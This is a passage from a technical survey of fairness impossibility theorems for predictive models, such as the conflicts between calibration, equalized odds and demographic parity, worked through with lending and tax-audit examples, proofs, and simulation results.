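Nearly all of these exceptions disappear if refused applicants must also be equally likely to have repaid in both groups. With base rates of 50% and 30%, 37.5% of the people this lender refuses in group 1 would have repaid, compared with 20.5% in group 2. Only a predictor that is always right or always wrong can satisfy both this stricter requirement and equalized odds.

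*The impossibility of "fairness"* (2017) also considers the ratio of predicted to actual positives in each group. Under equalized odds, this ratio is TPR − FPR + FPR/p, where p is the group's base rate, so groups with different base rates have the same ratio only if the false positive rate is zero.

### Demographic parity and calibration

Calibration within groups means that Y is independent of A given the score S, and demographic parity means that S is independent of A. Together they determine the base rate. For any group a,

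P(Y = 1 | A = a) = Σ P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) · P(S = s | A = a)

where the sum runs over all scores s. Calibration lets us drop A from the first factor, and demographic parity lets us drop it from the second. What remains is the same for every group, so the base rates must be equal. This conflict has no exceptions at all: a perfect score violates demographic parity, and a constant score violates calibration.

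The proof requires calibration at every score. Predictive parity, which covers only approvals, can coexist with demographic parity. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 people in group 1 repay and 500 of 1,000 in group 2, and that the lender approves 400 from each group, of whom 360 repay. Approval rates and precision are equal across the groups, but 73% of the people the lender refuses in group 1 would have repaid, compared with 23% in group 2.

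### The theorem for risk scores

Many tools report a probability instead of a decision. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved the best-known conflict for such scores. In the lending example, they require three things:

- **Calibration within groups**, in its strict form: of the people in each group with a score of 0.7, 70% repay.
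- **Balance for the positive class**: repayers have the same average score in both groups.
- **Balance for the negative class**: defaulters have the same average score in both groups.

The two balance conditions compare only averages, so they are weaker than equalized odds for a score. Any criterion that conflicts with them therefore also conflicts with equalized odds.

Let x be the average score of defaulters and y that of repayers. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

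(1 − p)x + py = p

The balance conditions make x and y the same in both groups. Subtracting group 2's equation from group 1's gives

(p₁ − p₂)(y − x) = p₁ − p₂

Either the base rates are equal, or y − x = 1. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so the second case requires every repayer to score 1 and every defaulter to score 0, which is perfect prediction.

The lender that scores applicants with good credit ratings at 90% and those with poor ratings at 40% is calibrated in both groups, but its scores are not balanced.

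| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 80% | 65% |
| Average score of all applicants | 80% | 65% |
| Average score of repayers | 85% | 75% |
| Average score of defaulters | 60% | 47% |

Better information would raise the average score of people who repay and lower the average score of people who default. But if the score is calibrated, these averages match across the two groups only when every repayer scores 100% and every defaulter scores 0%.

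When base rates are equal, a score can satisfy all three conditions. A lender who gives every applicant the common base rate as a score does so, but can't use that score to choose among applicants. A more informative score can still fail to satisfy all three, as the music school's best prediction did even though men and women had the same pass rate.

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that nearly satisfying all three conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. Their claim that demographic parity is inconsistent with the two balance conditions whenever base rates differ is slightly too strong, because a constant score satisfies demographic parity and both balance conditions at any base rates.

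The theorem assumes that scores are accurate probabilities, but full equalized odds also conflicts with the looser form of calibration. Under that form, a score of 0.7 can correspond to a repayment rate of 60%, as long as it does so in both groups. Matsui Smola and Smola replace each score with its corresponding repayment rate, which gives a strictly calibrated score, and apply the same argument. The only exception is a score that perfectly separates repayers from defaulters, whatever numbers it assigns to them.

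### Forerunners in educational testing

Researchers studying educational and employment tests encountered the same conflicts in the 1960s and 1970s. In 1971, Richard Darlington compared four definitions of a fair test, each of which prescribes a different correlation between group membership A and the test score R. Here r(A, Y) is the correlation between group membership and later performance Y, and r(R, Y) is the correlation between the test score and later performance. The last column assumes that r(A, Y) = 0.3 and r(R, Y) = 0.6.

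| Required correlation between A and R | Modern counterpart | Example |
|---|---|---|
| r(A, Y) / r(R, Y) | calibration within groups | 0.5 |
| r(A, Y) | equal gaps in scores and performance, in standard units | 0.3 |
| r(A, Y) · r(R, Y) | equalized odds | 0.18 |
| 0 | demographic parity | 0 |

The formula for equalized odds is the same as the formula for Woodworth and colleagues' equalized correlations. It agrees with the formula for calibration only if r(A, Y) is zero or the score is perfectly correlated with performance. These two conditions are the linear versions of Kleinberg and colleagues' two exceptions.

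Other criteria from this period have also returned under new names. Nancy Cole proposed in 1973 that applicants who would succeed should have the same chance of selection in every group, the criterion Hardt and colleagues call equal opportunity. Robert Thorndike proposed in 1971 that each group's share of places should be proportional to its share of successful candidates, which amounts to comparing each group's predicted positives with its actual positives.

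### Keeping calibration and one error rate

A lender could give up only part of equalized odds. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) examines calibrated scores that must match across groups on only one measure of error. That measure could be the average score of defaulters, the average amount by which repayers' scores fall below 1, or a weighted sum of the two.

Their method starts with the most accurate calibrated score available for each group. The lender then makes the predictions worse for the group with the smaller error by replacing the scores of randomly chosen members with that group's base rate. The scores stay calibrated because people chosen at random repay at the base rate on average.

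In the credit-rating example, the average score of defaulters is 60% in group 1 and 47% in group 2. To raise group 2's average to 60%, the lender has to ignore the credit ratings of 72% of that group and score them all at 65%. This lowers the average score of group 2's repayers from 75% to 68%, while group 1's stays at 85%. Matching the groups on one type of error therefore widens the gap on the other. Pleiss and colleagues show that within a group, a calibrated score's two errors are fixed multiples of each other, so they always rise and fall together.

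Sometimes the lender cannot equalize even one error rate. Suppose it wants repayers to have the same average score in both groups. It would have to lower the average for group 1's repayers from 85% to 75%. But if it ignored credit ratings and gave everyone in group 1 a score of 80%, that average would only fall to 80%. The lender therefore cannot equalize the averages unless it can predict group 2's repayments better.

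Pleiss and colleagues proved that when a solution exists, no calibrated score with the same property has lower error than the one this method produces. They found the result unsettling because the method withholds information about randomly chosen people, which few practitioners in medicine or criminal justice would accept. They suggest it may be better to choose either calibration or equal error rates. *Algorithmic Fairness with Monotone Likelihood Ratios* calls the randomization "an intuitively disturbing procedure" and favors calibration, arguing that equal error rates are not clearly desirable.

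### Weakening calibration

The lender could instead keep the two balance conditions and relax calibration. In 2022, the philosopher Benjamin Eva proposed base rate tracking, which requires the average score minus the base rate to be the same in every group. A lender whose scores are five points too high on average in every group satisfies it, even if no individual score is accurate. According to *Reevaluating COMPAS*, Eva considers base rate tracking at least necessary for fairness.

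Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, proved that the conflict remains. With x and y again standing for the average scores of defaulters and repayers,

average score − base rate = x − p(1 + x − y)

The balance conditions make x and y equal across groups. If the base rates differ, the right side is the same in both groups only when 1 + x − y = 0, which again means perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues' proof uses calibration only to fix the group averages, so the conflict does not depend on what each individual score means.

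Stewart and colleagues conclude that base rate tracking and equalized odds cannot both be necessary for fairness. They claim without proof that the same holds if groups must have equal ratios of average score to base rate, rather than equal differences, but this is false. A lender who gives everyone a score of zero satisfies the balance conditions and has a ratio of zero in every group. More generally, the ratio is y − x + x/p, where p is the group's base rate and y and x are the average scores of applicants who repay and those who don't. The balance conditions make y and x the same in every group, so the ratios are equal whenever x is zero. This can happen with useful scores too, for example if the lender gives a positive score only to applicants with enough collateral to be certain of repaying.

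Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, looked for a part of calibration that is compatible with equalized odds. Their criterion, Spanning, requires each group's base rate to lie between the lowest and highest scores its members receive. A lender would violate it by giving every member of a group a score of at least 50% when only 40% of them repay.

Spanning is compatible with equalized odds, but it is a weak requirement. For yes-or-no predictions, it holds whenever the lender approves and refuses at least one person each in every group. A lender who flips a coin for each applicant will almost always meet it. Nielsen and Stewart accept this weakness and present spanning as one necessary condition among several.

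### Calibrated scores with equal-error decisions

A lender can also apply the two criteria to different outputs. *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation* (2022) gives an example of this.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Repayers approved | 40 of 40 | 10 of 10 |
| Defaulters approved | 2 of 10 | 8 of 40 |
| Score for approved applicants | 40/42 = 95% | 10/18 = 56% |
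| Score for refused applicants | 0% | 0% |

The scores are calibrated, and the decisions satisfy equalized odds, with a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of 20% in both groups. This doesn't contradict Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem, because the scores are not balanced between the groups. Repayers score 95% in group 1 and 56% in group 2.

Stewart and colleagues note that Reich and Vijaykumar explored this approach in 2020, enforcing calibration on the score and equal error rates on the decisions based on it. A lender who controls both the score and the decisions can use it. Precision still differs between the groups, as Chouldechova's identity requires, so anyone who sees only the approvals should be less confident in the ones from group 2. If someone else makes the decision after seeing the score, the lender can't guarantee equal error rates.

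### Is calibration the only one that matters?

The conflicts would matter less if some of the criteria had nothing to do with fairness. Brian Hedden argued in 2021 that counterexamples refute every prominent statistical criterion except calibration within groups.

In Hedden's example, people in different rooms each have a coin with a known bias, and an algorithm predicts how each coin will land by reporting its exact chance of heads. Using the numbers from the credit-rating lender, suppose one room has 800 people whose coins land heads 90% of the time and 200 whose coins land heads 40% of the time, while the other room has 500 of each. Among people whose coins land heads, the average reported chance is 85% in the first room and 75% in the second, which violates equalized odds. Yet the algorithm has used the best possible information about each person and ignored which room they are in, so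 it is hard to see how it has treated anyone unfairly.

Nielsen and Stewart sympathize with the reply that real predictors never know the objective chance of an outcome, if people's behaviour has such chances at all. They consider this a difference in kind between the coin example and real prediction, so the example would not show what fairness requires of a lender or a court. Søgaard and colleagues argued in 2024 that the example is not a standard machine-learning problem, because nobody can test the algorithm on a fresh sample from the same population. Viganò and colleagues also reject the counterexample, and Grant has defended equalized odds as a requirement of fairness.

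The reply about objective chances is somewhat persuasive. Hedden's algorithm has equally good information about both rooms, so its unequal error rates, unlike the music school's, cannot come from having worse information about one of them. The coin example shows that unequal error rates are not always unfair, which is a good reason to reject equalized odds as a universal requirement. But unequal error rates may still be harmful when better information could reduce them.

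Calibration alone also has the same weakness as parity by signal, because it lets a lender ignore differences between individuals. A lender that scores everyone in group 1 at 80% and everyone in group 2 at 65% is perfectly calibrated, but if it lends only above 70%, it refuses everyone in group 2.

Matsui Smola and Smola argue instead that no fixed list of criteria can certify fairness. They prove that if two groups' features have different distributions, a predictor can pass any finite list of comparisons between those distributions even though another comparison would reveal a difference. This result shows less than it seems to, because a difference between groups is not always an injustice, and they acknowledge that whether it matters depends on the application. They advise choosing criteria for the setting, perhaps equal error rates in criminal justice and equal selection rates in hiring.

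### Different criteria for different causal paths

In *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2023) use a causal diagram to try to settle the conflict between demographic parity and predictive parity. They use "predictive parity" in the broad sense that every prediction must mean the same thing in each group. They divide the association between race and the prediction into direct, indirect and spurious parts, as Zhang and Bareinboim did for error rates, and then divide the association between race and the actual outcome in the same way.

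Someone has to decide which of these parts are acceptable. American law has a similar idea, called business necessity, under which an employer may sometimes use a characteristic associated with race because it is relevant to the job. Plečko and Bareinboim then apply a different rule to each kind:

- If a part is unacceptable, it must be zero in the predictions. Applied to every part, this rule gives demographic parity.
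- If a part is acceptable, it must be as large in the predictions as in the actual outcome. They associate this rule with predictive parity.

The paper illustrates the method with COMPAS. Suppose a court accepts differences that come from age and sex, but not those that come from race directly or through criminal record.

| Part of the association | Acceptable? | Size in actual reoffending | Size in COMPAS predictions | Result |
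|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | no | 0.1 points | 6.0 points | fails |
| Indirect, through criminal record | no | 5.1 points | 7.7 points | fails |
| Spurious, through age and sex | yes | 3.2 points | 3.8 points | passes |

The spurious part passes because the difference between 3.2 and 3.8 is within the margin of error. Plečko and Bareinboim then built a predictor that passes all three tests. It is closer to demographic parity than COMPAS is, but less well calibrated.

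The method therefore replaces a choice between two criteria with a decision about each causal path, but the conflict remains. Decisions about paths are often easier to argue about, because a court can discuss whether criminal records are a fair basis for a prediction more readily than it can discuss conditional independence. The calculations assume no hidden confounding, so an unmeasured common cause could lead the court to attribute a difference to the wrong path.

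The scheme also does not guarantee predictive parity when every part is acceptable. If the predictions match the outcome on all the parts, the difference between the groups' average predictions equals the difference in their base rates. This is called base rate tracking, and it can hold without predictive parity. For example, suppose race is the only variable in the diagram, 80% of group 1 and 50% of group 2 repay, and the lender uses a lottery to approve 80% of group 1 and 50% of group 2. The lender passes the test, but 80% of approved applicants repay in group 1 and only 50% in group 2.

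This reconciliation does not include equalized odds because, by Stewart and colleagues' theorem, an imperfect predictor that matches the outcome on every path cannot satisfy equalized odds when base rates differ.

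## How the impossibility results relate to one another

An attainability theorem, such as Tang and Zhang's, establishes whether any nontrivial predictor can satisfy a single criterion, here equalized odds, given how the data arise and which predictors the lender may use. A conflict theorem, such as Kleinberg and colleagues', covers two or more criteria and shows that when base rates differ, no imperfect predictor satisfies them all, however the lender builds it.

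Neither kind of theorem implies the other, because they depend on different facts about the population. Equalized odds compares people with the same outcome, so whether a rule satisfies it depends only on how the features are distributed within each combination of group and outcome. The conflict theorems depend on how common each outcome is in each group, which can change while those feature distributions stay the same, and vice versa.

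In Tang and Zhang's two-valued example, the only deterministic rules that satisfy equalized odds are approving everyone and refusing everyone. Suppose half of each group now repays, but the distribution of features among each group's repayers and defaulters stays the same. Every rule has the same error rates as before, so those two are still the only deterministic rules that satisfy equalized odds. But base rates are now equal, so no conflict theorem applies. The randomized rule from that example now approves half of each group, and 60% of those approved in each group repay, so equalized odds, demographic parity and predictive parity all hold.

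The programming advertisement is the opposite case. Showing it to everyone who visits Stack Exchange satisfies equalized odds without any randomness. But a larger share of men than of women are programmers, so the conflict theorems apply. Among the people who see the advertisement, 87% of the men are programmers, but only 64% of the women are.

The conflict and attainability theorems overlap for one predictor, the expected outcome given A and X. This is the most accurate score, and it is always calibrated within groups, so it must violate equalized odds if base rates differ and prediction is imperfect. Ordinary training often produces nearly calibrated scores too. *Classification* describes a model trained on census income data from California, Texas and Florida that was nearly calibrated for the three largest racial groups, although nobody had required it to be. The conflict theorems thus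 explain why a lender who pursues only accuracy will usually violate equalized odds. The attainability theorems address whether a lender willing to give up some accuracy could satisfy it.

### The accounting identity

Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem shows that some criterion must fail. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, derived an exact equation for the size of the failure. They assume that the score S is globally calibrated, so that 70% of all people with a score of 0.7 repay, although the rate may differ between groups. Let A be 1 for group 1 and 0 for group 2. They measure two kinds of gap:

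- **Miscalibration** at a given score is group 1's repayment rate minus group 2's, among people with that score.
- **Imbalance** at a given outcome is group 1's average score minus group 2's, among people with that outcome.

Each gap gets a weight, which is the share of the population with that score or outcome, multiplied by group 1's share of those people and by group 2's share. A score that only one group receives therefore has no weight. Let C be the weighted sum of miscalibration over all scores, and B the weighted sum of imbalance over all outcomes. Both are average covariances:

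C = E[cov(Y, A | S)] and B = E[cov(S, A | Y)]

The proof uses the law of total covariance. If we group people by a third variable, the covariance of two variables equals the average of their covariances within the groups plus the covariance of their group averages.

1. Sort people by score. Global calibration makes the average outcome at each score equal to the score itself, so

   cov(Y, A) = C + cov(S, A)

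2. Sort people by outcome instead:

   cov(S, A) = B + cov(E[S | Y], E[A | Y])

3. Sorting by outcome also gives cov(Y, A) = cov(Y, E[A | Y]). Combining the three equations,

   B + C = cov(Y − E[S | Y], E[A | Y])

4. If Y is 0 or 1, this covariance is var(Y) times the change in Y − E[S | Y] from defaulters to repayers, times the change in E[A | Y]. The first change is 1 minus the gap between repayers' and defaulters' average scores. For a globally calibrated score, that gap is var(S)/var(Y), and var(Y) − var(S) is the mean squared error (MSE). Therefore

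   B + C = MSE × [P(A = 1 | Y = 1) − P(A = 1 | Y = 0)]

The bracket is group 1's share of repayers minus its share of defaulters, which is zero exactly when base rates are equal.

Suppose each group has 1,000 members, and 60% of group 1 and 40% of group 2 repay. Group 1 then makes up 60% of repayers and 40% of defaulters, a difference of 0.2. If the mean squared error is 0.2, B and C must add up to 0.04. The following two scores both have this error, because each gives 80% of people a score of 50% and predicts the other 20% with certainty.

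| | First score, group 1 | First score, group 2 | Second score, group 1 | Second score, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People scored 100% | 200 | 0 | 120 | 80 |
| People scored 50% | 800 | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| People scored 0% | 0 | 200 | 80 | 120 |
| Repayment rate at a score of 50% | 50% | 50% | 60% | 40% |
| Average score of repayers | 67% | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Average score of defaulters | 50% | 33% | 40% | 40% |

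The first score is calibrated within groups, so C is zero and B is 0.04. Each outcome has a weight of 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.12, so the two gaps in average scores must add up to 0.04/0.12, or 1/3. Here each gap is 1/6. Another calibrated score with the same error could split the total differently between the two gaps, but the total would still be 1/3.

The second score satisfies equalized odds, so B is zero and C is 0.04. All of C comes from people scored 50%, whose repayment rates differ by 0.2 between the groups. The weight at that score is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2.

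Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem is the case in which every gap is zero. The left side of the identity is then zero, so either the score has no error or the base rates are equal.

If a lender adjusts its score without changing the mean squared error, it can only shift the total between B and C. A less accurate score makes the total larger. Halving the error in the example would halve the total, and the gaps of a score calibrated within groups would then add up to 1/6. Elzayn and Goldin conclude that accuracy and fairness are complements when the outcome is binary. They also checked the identity on benchmark data.

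This conclusion is true only of the net total, because gaps in opposite directions cancel, as they acknowledge. At the music school, men and women had the same pass rate, so the total is zero. But the women who went on to pass were still at a disadvantage, because their average prediction was 0.08 lower than that of the men who passed. Among students who failed, the average prediction was 0.08 higher for women, which cancels the first gap.

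The identity also applies to yes-or-no decisions. Everyone approved gets the overall precision as a score, and everyone refused gets the share of refused applicants who would have repaid. For the lender in the first lending table, the total is 0.041, all of it miscalibration because the error rates are equal. The gap in precision, 97% against 89%, contributes 0.011. The other 0.030, which an auditor who compared only precision would miss, comes from refused applicants, of whom 47% in group 1 and 18% in group 2 would have repaid.

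A lender who requires calibration for both approved and refused applicants can still choose among the classifiers that meet this requirement. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) gives an algorithm for finding the one that deviates least from equalized odds.

### Outcomes with more than two values

The first three steps of the proof hold for any numerical outcome, so B + C is the covariance between group 1's share at each level of the outcome and the average prediction error at that level. With a continuous outcome, this covariance can be zero even if predictions are imperfect and the groups' outcomes differ.

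In a lending version of Elzayn and Goldin's example, Y is the share of a loan that an applicant repays, and it is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The lender knows only X, which is 1 if Y will be above one half and 0 otherwise. The lender predicts that applicants with X = 1 will repay a share of 0.75 and that the rest will repay 0.25. Group 1 makes up 90% of the applicants with X = 1 and 10% of those with X = 0, and group membership has no other connection with Y.

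Group 1 repays 70% on average and group 2 repays 30%. In both groups, applicants with a prediction of 0.75 repay 75% on average and those with a prediction of 0.25 repay 25%, so the predictions are calibrated within groups. They also satisfy equalized odds, because Y determines X and X determines the prediction. They explain three quarters of the variance in repayment but are far from perfect.

Three outcomes are enough for such an exception. Suppose a lender can identify defaulters with certainty but can't tell late repayment from full repayment. If late repayers make up the same share of repayers in each group, both criteria hold, however much the default rates differ. With only two outcomes, a prediction determined by the outcome is either perfect or constant.

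These examples work because each prediction rules out some outcomes. Nobody with a prediction of 0.75 repays less than half. *Classification* proves that equalized odds and calibration conflict for any number of outcomes, but assumes that every combination of group, prediction and outcome is possible. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* needs much less, namely a single prediction j that can occur with every outcome. Calibration here has to mean that people with the same prediction have the same distribution of outcomes in every group. By Bayes' rule, for any group a and outcome k,

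P(Y = k | a) = P(Y = k | j, a) · P(j | a) / P(j | k, a)

Calibration lets us drop a from the first factor, and equalized odds lets us drop it from the denominator, so the right side becomes P(Y = k) · P(j | a)/P(j). The ratio P(j | a)/P(j) is the same for every outcome, and the outcome probabilities sum to 1, so the ratio must be 1. Every group therefore has the same distribution of outcomes.

The same reasoning applies to densities, so the conflict carries over to the linear model with Gaussian noise, where every prediction can occur with every outcome. In the example where 1.5X satisfies equalized odds, people with the same prediction still repay, on average, one unit more for each additional unit of A.

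Elzayn and Goldin restore the conflict in another way, which works even when some combinations are impossible. They require that

- the score is globally calibrated;
- group 1's share never falls as the outcome rises, or never rises;
- the average score never changes by more than the outcome does, so that people whose outcomes differ by 0.1 have average scores at most 0.1 apart.

The third condition means that the average error, Y − E[S | Y], never falls as Y rises. If every gap is zero, the covariance between this error and group 1's share at each value of Y is also zero. But when two quantities each move in only one direction as Y rises, their covariance is zero only if one of them is constant. So either group membership is independent of the outcome, or the average error is always zero, which for a globally calibrated score means perfect prediction.

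The lending example violates only the third condition, because the prediction jumps from 0.25 to 0.75 as repayment rises past one half. For any globally calibrated score, a straight line fitted to the scores as a function of the outcome has a slope of at most 1, so violations have to be local jumps like this one. A prediction of income from someone's tax bracket would also jump, since income determines the bracket. This prediction would satisfy both criteria only if the groups had the same distribution of incomes within each bracket, which is unlikely to be exactly true.

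The conflict between equalized odds and demographic parity also has exceptions when there are three possible outcomes. Suppose the lender approves 20% of defaulters, 50% of late repayers and 80% of full repayers in both groups.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defaulters | 300 | 200 |
| Late repayers | 400 | 600 |
| Full repayers | 300 | 200 |
| Applicants approved | 60 + 200 + 240 = 500 | 40 + 300 + 160 = 500 |

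Group 1 has more people at both extremes, and the two differences cancel. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* proves that the criteria can hold together only when differences cancel in this way, and describes this as very rare without deliberate intervention.

Demographic parity and calibration cannot both hold when outcome distributions differ between groups, no matter how many values the outcome can take. Demographic parity makes the score independent of group membership A, and calibration means that A adds nothing about the outcome once the score is known. Together, they imply that A is independent of the score and outcome jointly, and therefore of the outcome alone, which contradicts the assumed difference between groups.

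### The Pokémon theorem

Full equalized odds for a score requires the groups' error rates to match at every threshold. There are infinitely many thresholds, and an auditor can check only some of them. Suppose half of each group's repayers score between 600 and 700, with group 1's all near 620 and group 2's all near 680. If the other repayers' scores are distributed identically in both groups, approval rates among repayers match at thresholds of 600 and 700. But a lender who approves everyone above 650 would approve all of the repayers in this range from group 2 and none from group 1.

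Matsui Smola and Smola prove that, for any finite list of fairness criteria, two groups can satisfy every criterion on the list and still differ in a way that another criterion would detect. They call this the Pokémon theorem, after the slogan about catching them all. They represent the difference between the two groups' distributions as a vector in an infinite-dimensional space. Each criterion tests one direction and is satisfied if the vector has no component in that direction. A list of m criteria covers at most m dimensions, so a nonzero vector can be perpendicular to all of them. A further criterion that tests the vector's own direction would then detect the difference.

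The theorem needs data that can take infinitely many values. If a score has only d possible values, d − 1 well-chosen comparisons are enough to show that two distributions are equal.

The Pokémon theorem concerns what passing the criteria on its list establishes. Unlike a conflict theorem, it does not need unequal base rates, and the criteria can all hold together. Matsui Smola and Smola describe it as the source of the classical conflicts, because completing the list for any two of equalized odds, demographic parity and calibration brings back the conflict between them. That description seems too strong for the two conflicts that involve calibration, because they prove those using only average scores and unequal base rates.

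The connection is closer for approximate results. If a calibrated score passes the best m checks of equalized odds for each outcome, its average absolute error in either group is at most

1 / (√(m + 1) × base-rate gap)

With base rates of 60% and 40%, passing 99 checks limits the average error to 0.5. Scoring everyone at their group's base rate gives an average error of 0.48, so this limit does not rule out a score that ignores individual differences. Lowering the limit to 0.1 takes 2,499 checks. Matsui Smola and Smola present this as a result about rates, not as a certificate for any particular score.

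Their trade-off curve is more useful in practice. For a yes-or-no decision, let D be the gap in approval rates and R the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates. In each group,

|TPR − FPR| ≤ (D + R) / base-rate gap

The left side measures how well the decision separates repayers from defaulters. If the decision satisfies equalized odds, R is zero and the two sides are equal. If the lender then refuses a randomly chosen half of all applicants and treats the rest as before, the separation and the approval gap both halve. By varying the fraction it refuses at random, the lender can move along a straight line relating separation to the approval gap.

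The two kinds of theorem determine different properties of this line. The gap in base rates sets its slope, and attainability sets its length, because the line ends at the greatest separation any predictor can achieve under equalized odds. In Tang and Zhang's original two-valued example, a lender who randomizes can reach 20 points of separation, with an approval gap of 8.3 points. A lender restricted to deterministic rules can't move from the line's starting point. A lender can go beyond the end of the line only by violating equalized odds, and the best achievable separation then falls below the limit.

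Keeping the approval gap small under equalized odds can require many errors. If half of all applicants repay and base rates differ by 20 points between groups, a lender who satisfies equalized odds and keeps the approval gap to 4 points must be wrong about at least 40% of applicants.

### When people respond to the rule

All these results treat the base rates as fixed. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, let them depend on the rule. Suppose that a tax office decides whom to audit. Each person chooses whether to file honestly, at a private cost c, and gains r from avoiding an audit. Counting "no audit" as the positive prediction, an honest filer avoids one with probability TPR and a dishonest filer with probability FPR. A person therefore files honestly if

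c ≤ r × (TPR − FPR)

The office can now equalize the groups' error rates by randomizing. Because its information is useful in both groups, it can do this and still tell honest filers from dishonest ones. It then changes r, the stakes, for one group until the same share of each group files honestly. With equal base rates and equal error rates, precision is equal too, so equalized odds and predictive parity both hold. This does not contradict the conflict theorems, which have an exception for equal base rates. In the accounting identity, the bracket becomes zero, so the total is zero however many mistakes the office makes.

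The drawback is usually that the same decision has different consequences for different groups. In Penn and Patty's first example, the cost of filing honestly follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 in group X and on 1 in group Y. People whose cost is below zero file honestly even without incentives, which is 50% of group X and 16% of group Y. If TPR − FPR is 0.5, equalizing these rates requires stakes that are 2 units higher for group Y than for group X. For instance, stakes of 0 for X and 2 for Y bring both groups to 50%.

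Penn and Patty prove that unequal stakes are unavoidable when one group has higher costs throughout, meaning that a smaller share of its members falls below any given cost. Otherwise, both groups have the same share of members below some cost, and common stakes can use that cost as the cut-off. Whether this cut-off is desirable depends on where it lies.

| Costs in group X (mean, standard deviation) | Costs in group Y | Honest without incentives | Common cut-off | Honest with equal stakes |
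|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 50% and 16% | none | never equal |
| 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 50% and 16% | 2 | 84% in both |
| 0, 2 | −1, 1 | 50% and 84% | −2 | 16% in both |

In the last row, the office would have to penalize people for avoiding an audit, which discourages honesty in both groups. Penn and Patty say this violates a further criterion, aligned incentives, which requires that a rule never make honest behaviour less common.

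The model applies only where people can respond before the decision. It could not help with a prediction based on past convictions, or with a medical diagnosis. The designer also has to know how costs are distributed in each group, and the law may forbid setting different stakes by race or sex. Still, the result takes into account that a lender's terms can affect who repays, which the fixed-population theorems leave out.

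### Limits from unequal difficulty

*No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) studies a different kind of limit, on the ratio between two groups' average losses, such as their error rates. If the lowest possible error rate is 10% in one group and 30% in an equally large one, the lowest possible overall error rate is 20%. Making the two groups' rates equal raises the overall rate to at least 30%, because the lender can equalize them only by making worse decisions about the easier group. Other theorems in the paper show that disparities can also come from finite samples and from models too simple to represent one group.

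When the groups are equally hard to predict, the most accurate rule has equal error rates, so the first theorem does not show that every decision rule is "either bad or unfair", as Than summarizes it. Than also presents equalized odds as a special case of the theorem, in which the only cost is, for example, refusing applicants who would have repaid. The average of this cost over a group is the false negative rate multiplied by the base rate, so groups with equal costs can have different false negative rates. The theorem also requires a cost that no rule can avoid, but approving everyone reduces this one to zero.

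### The results side by side

| Result | Outcome | Assumptions | What is impossible | What escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and Zhang, linear model | continuous | A and Y associated; at least one noise term not Gaussian | equalized odds for a linear predictor that uses the features | Gaussian noise in both terms |
| Tang and Zhang, deterministic classifiers | classes | features with few possible values | equalized odds for a nontrivial predictor, except by coincidence | for two classes, randomizing, if the features are informative in every group |
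| Kleinberg and colleagues | two-valued | unequal base rates | strict calibration with equal average scores at each outcome | perfect prediction |
| Chouldechova | two-valued | unequal base rates | equalized odds with predictive parity | approving no defaulters, or no repayers |
| *Classification* | any | A and Y associated | demographic parity with calibration | nothing |
| *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* | classes | A and Y associated; one prediction possible at every outcome | equalized odds with calibration | predictions that each rule out some outcome |
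| Elzayn and Goldin, identity | two-valued | global calibration | changing the net total of miscalibration and imbalance while error and group shares stay fixed | gaps in opposite directions, which cancel |
| Elzayn and Goldin, regression | continuous | global calibration; group share moves in one direction; average score changes no faster than the outcome | calibration with equal average scores at each outcome | scores that jump, perfect prediction, or A independent of Y |
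| Matsui Smola and Smola, Pokémon theorem | any | data with infinitely many possible values | establishing that two distributions are equal with a finite list of criteria | data with finitely many values |
| Matsui Smola and Smola, trade-off | two-valued | unequal base rates | separating the outcomes by more than (D + R) / base-rate gap | accepting larger gaps between groups |
| Penn and Patty | two-valued, chosen by the people judged | one group has higher costs throughout | equalized odds and predictive parity with equal stakes, for an informative rule | unequal stakes |
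| Than | any with a measurable cost | an unavoidable cost in one group | equal average costs below that group's minimum | groups that are equally hard to predict, which can have equal costs at no loss |

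## Evidence from simulations and benchmark data

The theorems establish which predictors could satisfy equalized odds exactly, given unlimited data. Experiments indicate how large the violations are when a real training method has only a few hundred or a few thousand records, and how much reducing them lowers accuracy.

### Simulated regression

Tang and Zhang generated data from their linear model with a hidden mediator, setting q = 0.7, b = 0.6, c = 0.9 and d = 0.6. All the noise was uniform in one version and Laplace-distributed in the other. They then trained neural networks, which can learn nonlinear formulas, and penalized any dependence between the prediction and A given Y. The deterministic network took A and X as inputs, and the randomized one also took a fresh random number for each prediction.

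After training, the researchers ran a statistical test for violations of equalized odds. A p-value above 0.05 means that the test did not detect a violation. They repeated each experiment ten times.

| | No fairness penalty | Deterministic, with penalty | Randomized, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise: mean squared error | 0.003 | 0.059 | 0.058 |
| Uniform noise: runs with no violation detected | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
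| Laplace noise: mean squared error | 0.004 | 0.061 | 0.061 |
| Laplace noise: runs with no violation detected | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The difference between one run and eight is too large to be chance, so the randomized networks did better on this test with about the same error.

The errors are harder to interpret. In the model as stated, the variance in Y that A and X don't explain is 0.008 with uniform noise and 0.195 with Laplace noise, and no predictor can have a lower expected error. Tang and Zhang presumably rescaled the outcome, but they don't report its variance on the new scale. It is therefore unclear whether the penalized networks predict much better than a constant prediction, which would satisfy equalized odds trivially.

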